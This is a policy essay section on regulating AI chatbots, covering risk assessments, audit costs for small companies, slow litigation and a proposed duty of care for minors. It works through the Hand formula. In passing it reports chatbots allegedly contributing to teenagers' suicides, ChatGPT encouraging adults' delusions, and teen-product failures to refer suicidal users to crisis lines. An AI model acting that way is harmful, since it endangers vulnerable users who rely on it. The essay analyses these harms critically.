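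### Paperwork, small companies and delay

A company can write a risk assessment without changing anything. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta's first four annual reports identified the risk, but it stayed largely unchanged throughout. Meta can still contest the finding, but if it is right, the four assessments did little to protect users from losing money to scams.

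The reports were still useful to the Commission, because Meta could hardly claim that it didn't know about the scams. Regulators can also challenge the assessments themselves. Ofcom opened its *Investigation into Meta's compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026) on 6 October. Companies would find it harder to treat an assessment as paperwork if they had to state in it which test result would stop the launch, and then compare their forecast with the actual rate of harm three months later.

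Fixed rules can also favour large companies. A $200,000 annual audit would take 20% of revenue at a company that earns $1 million a year, but 0.002% at one that earns $10 billion. The DSA addresses this by exempting smaller services from its most expensive duties. But a small companion app can seriously harm each of its users, and Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards. It makes more sense to exempt small companies from the audit than from the need for a crisis protocol.

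Lawsuits avoid both problems because courts examine what happened rather than a form, but they come late. Florida sued over the GPT-4o launch two years after it happened. Forty-two attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta in 2023. About three years later, in August 2026, Meta and nearly every state agreed to a settlement that included stronger protections for children.

The company may not survive long enough to pay, either. Character.AI, which faced claims that its chatbots had contributed to several teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Disney made the opening bid of $20 million for a licence to its technology. The prospect of a lawsuit can still make a cautious company test more before launch, but it does little to deter a start-up that expects to succeed or go bankrupt before the case reaches a jury.

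### The proposed duty of care

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot companies. The companies would have to evaluate the risks to minors and publish the results, to show that they had taken precautions while designing, developing and operating their products. If a child was harmed anyway, a court could hold the company liable for failing to take reasonable care.

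American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under the formula, a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a $100,000 trial would prevent one serious injury per 100,000 users, and a court values each injury at $1 million. With 2,000 users, the trial would prevent an expected loss of $20,000, which is less than its cost, so it would not be required. With a million users, the expected loss is $10 million, and skipping the trial would be hard to defend. Courts rarely do the calculation so literally, but it shows how the same standard can require more precautions as a rollout widens.

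Because of that flexibility, a company can't be sure before launch what a court will later call reasonable. Lawyers may respond by ordering more documents instead of better tests. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by having a regulator publish minimum tests for common harms, while leaving companies responsible for risks specific to their own products.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also argues that, under such a law, OpenAI could likely have caught the failures in ChatGPT for Teens before launch. The argument is plausible for a simple fault, such as not directing a suicidal teenager to a crisis line, because a few hundred test conversations should reveal it. The argument is less convincing for dependence that develops over months. The law would also do little for the adults whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged in 2025, because the proposed duty concerns harm to minors.
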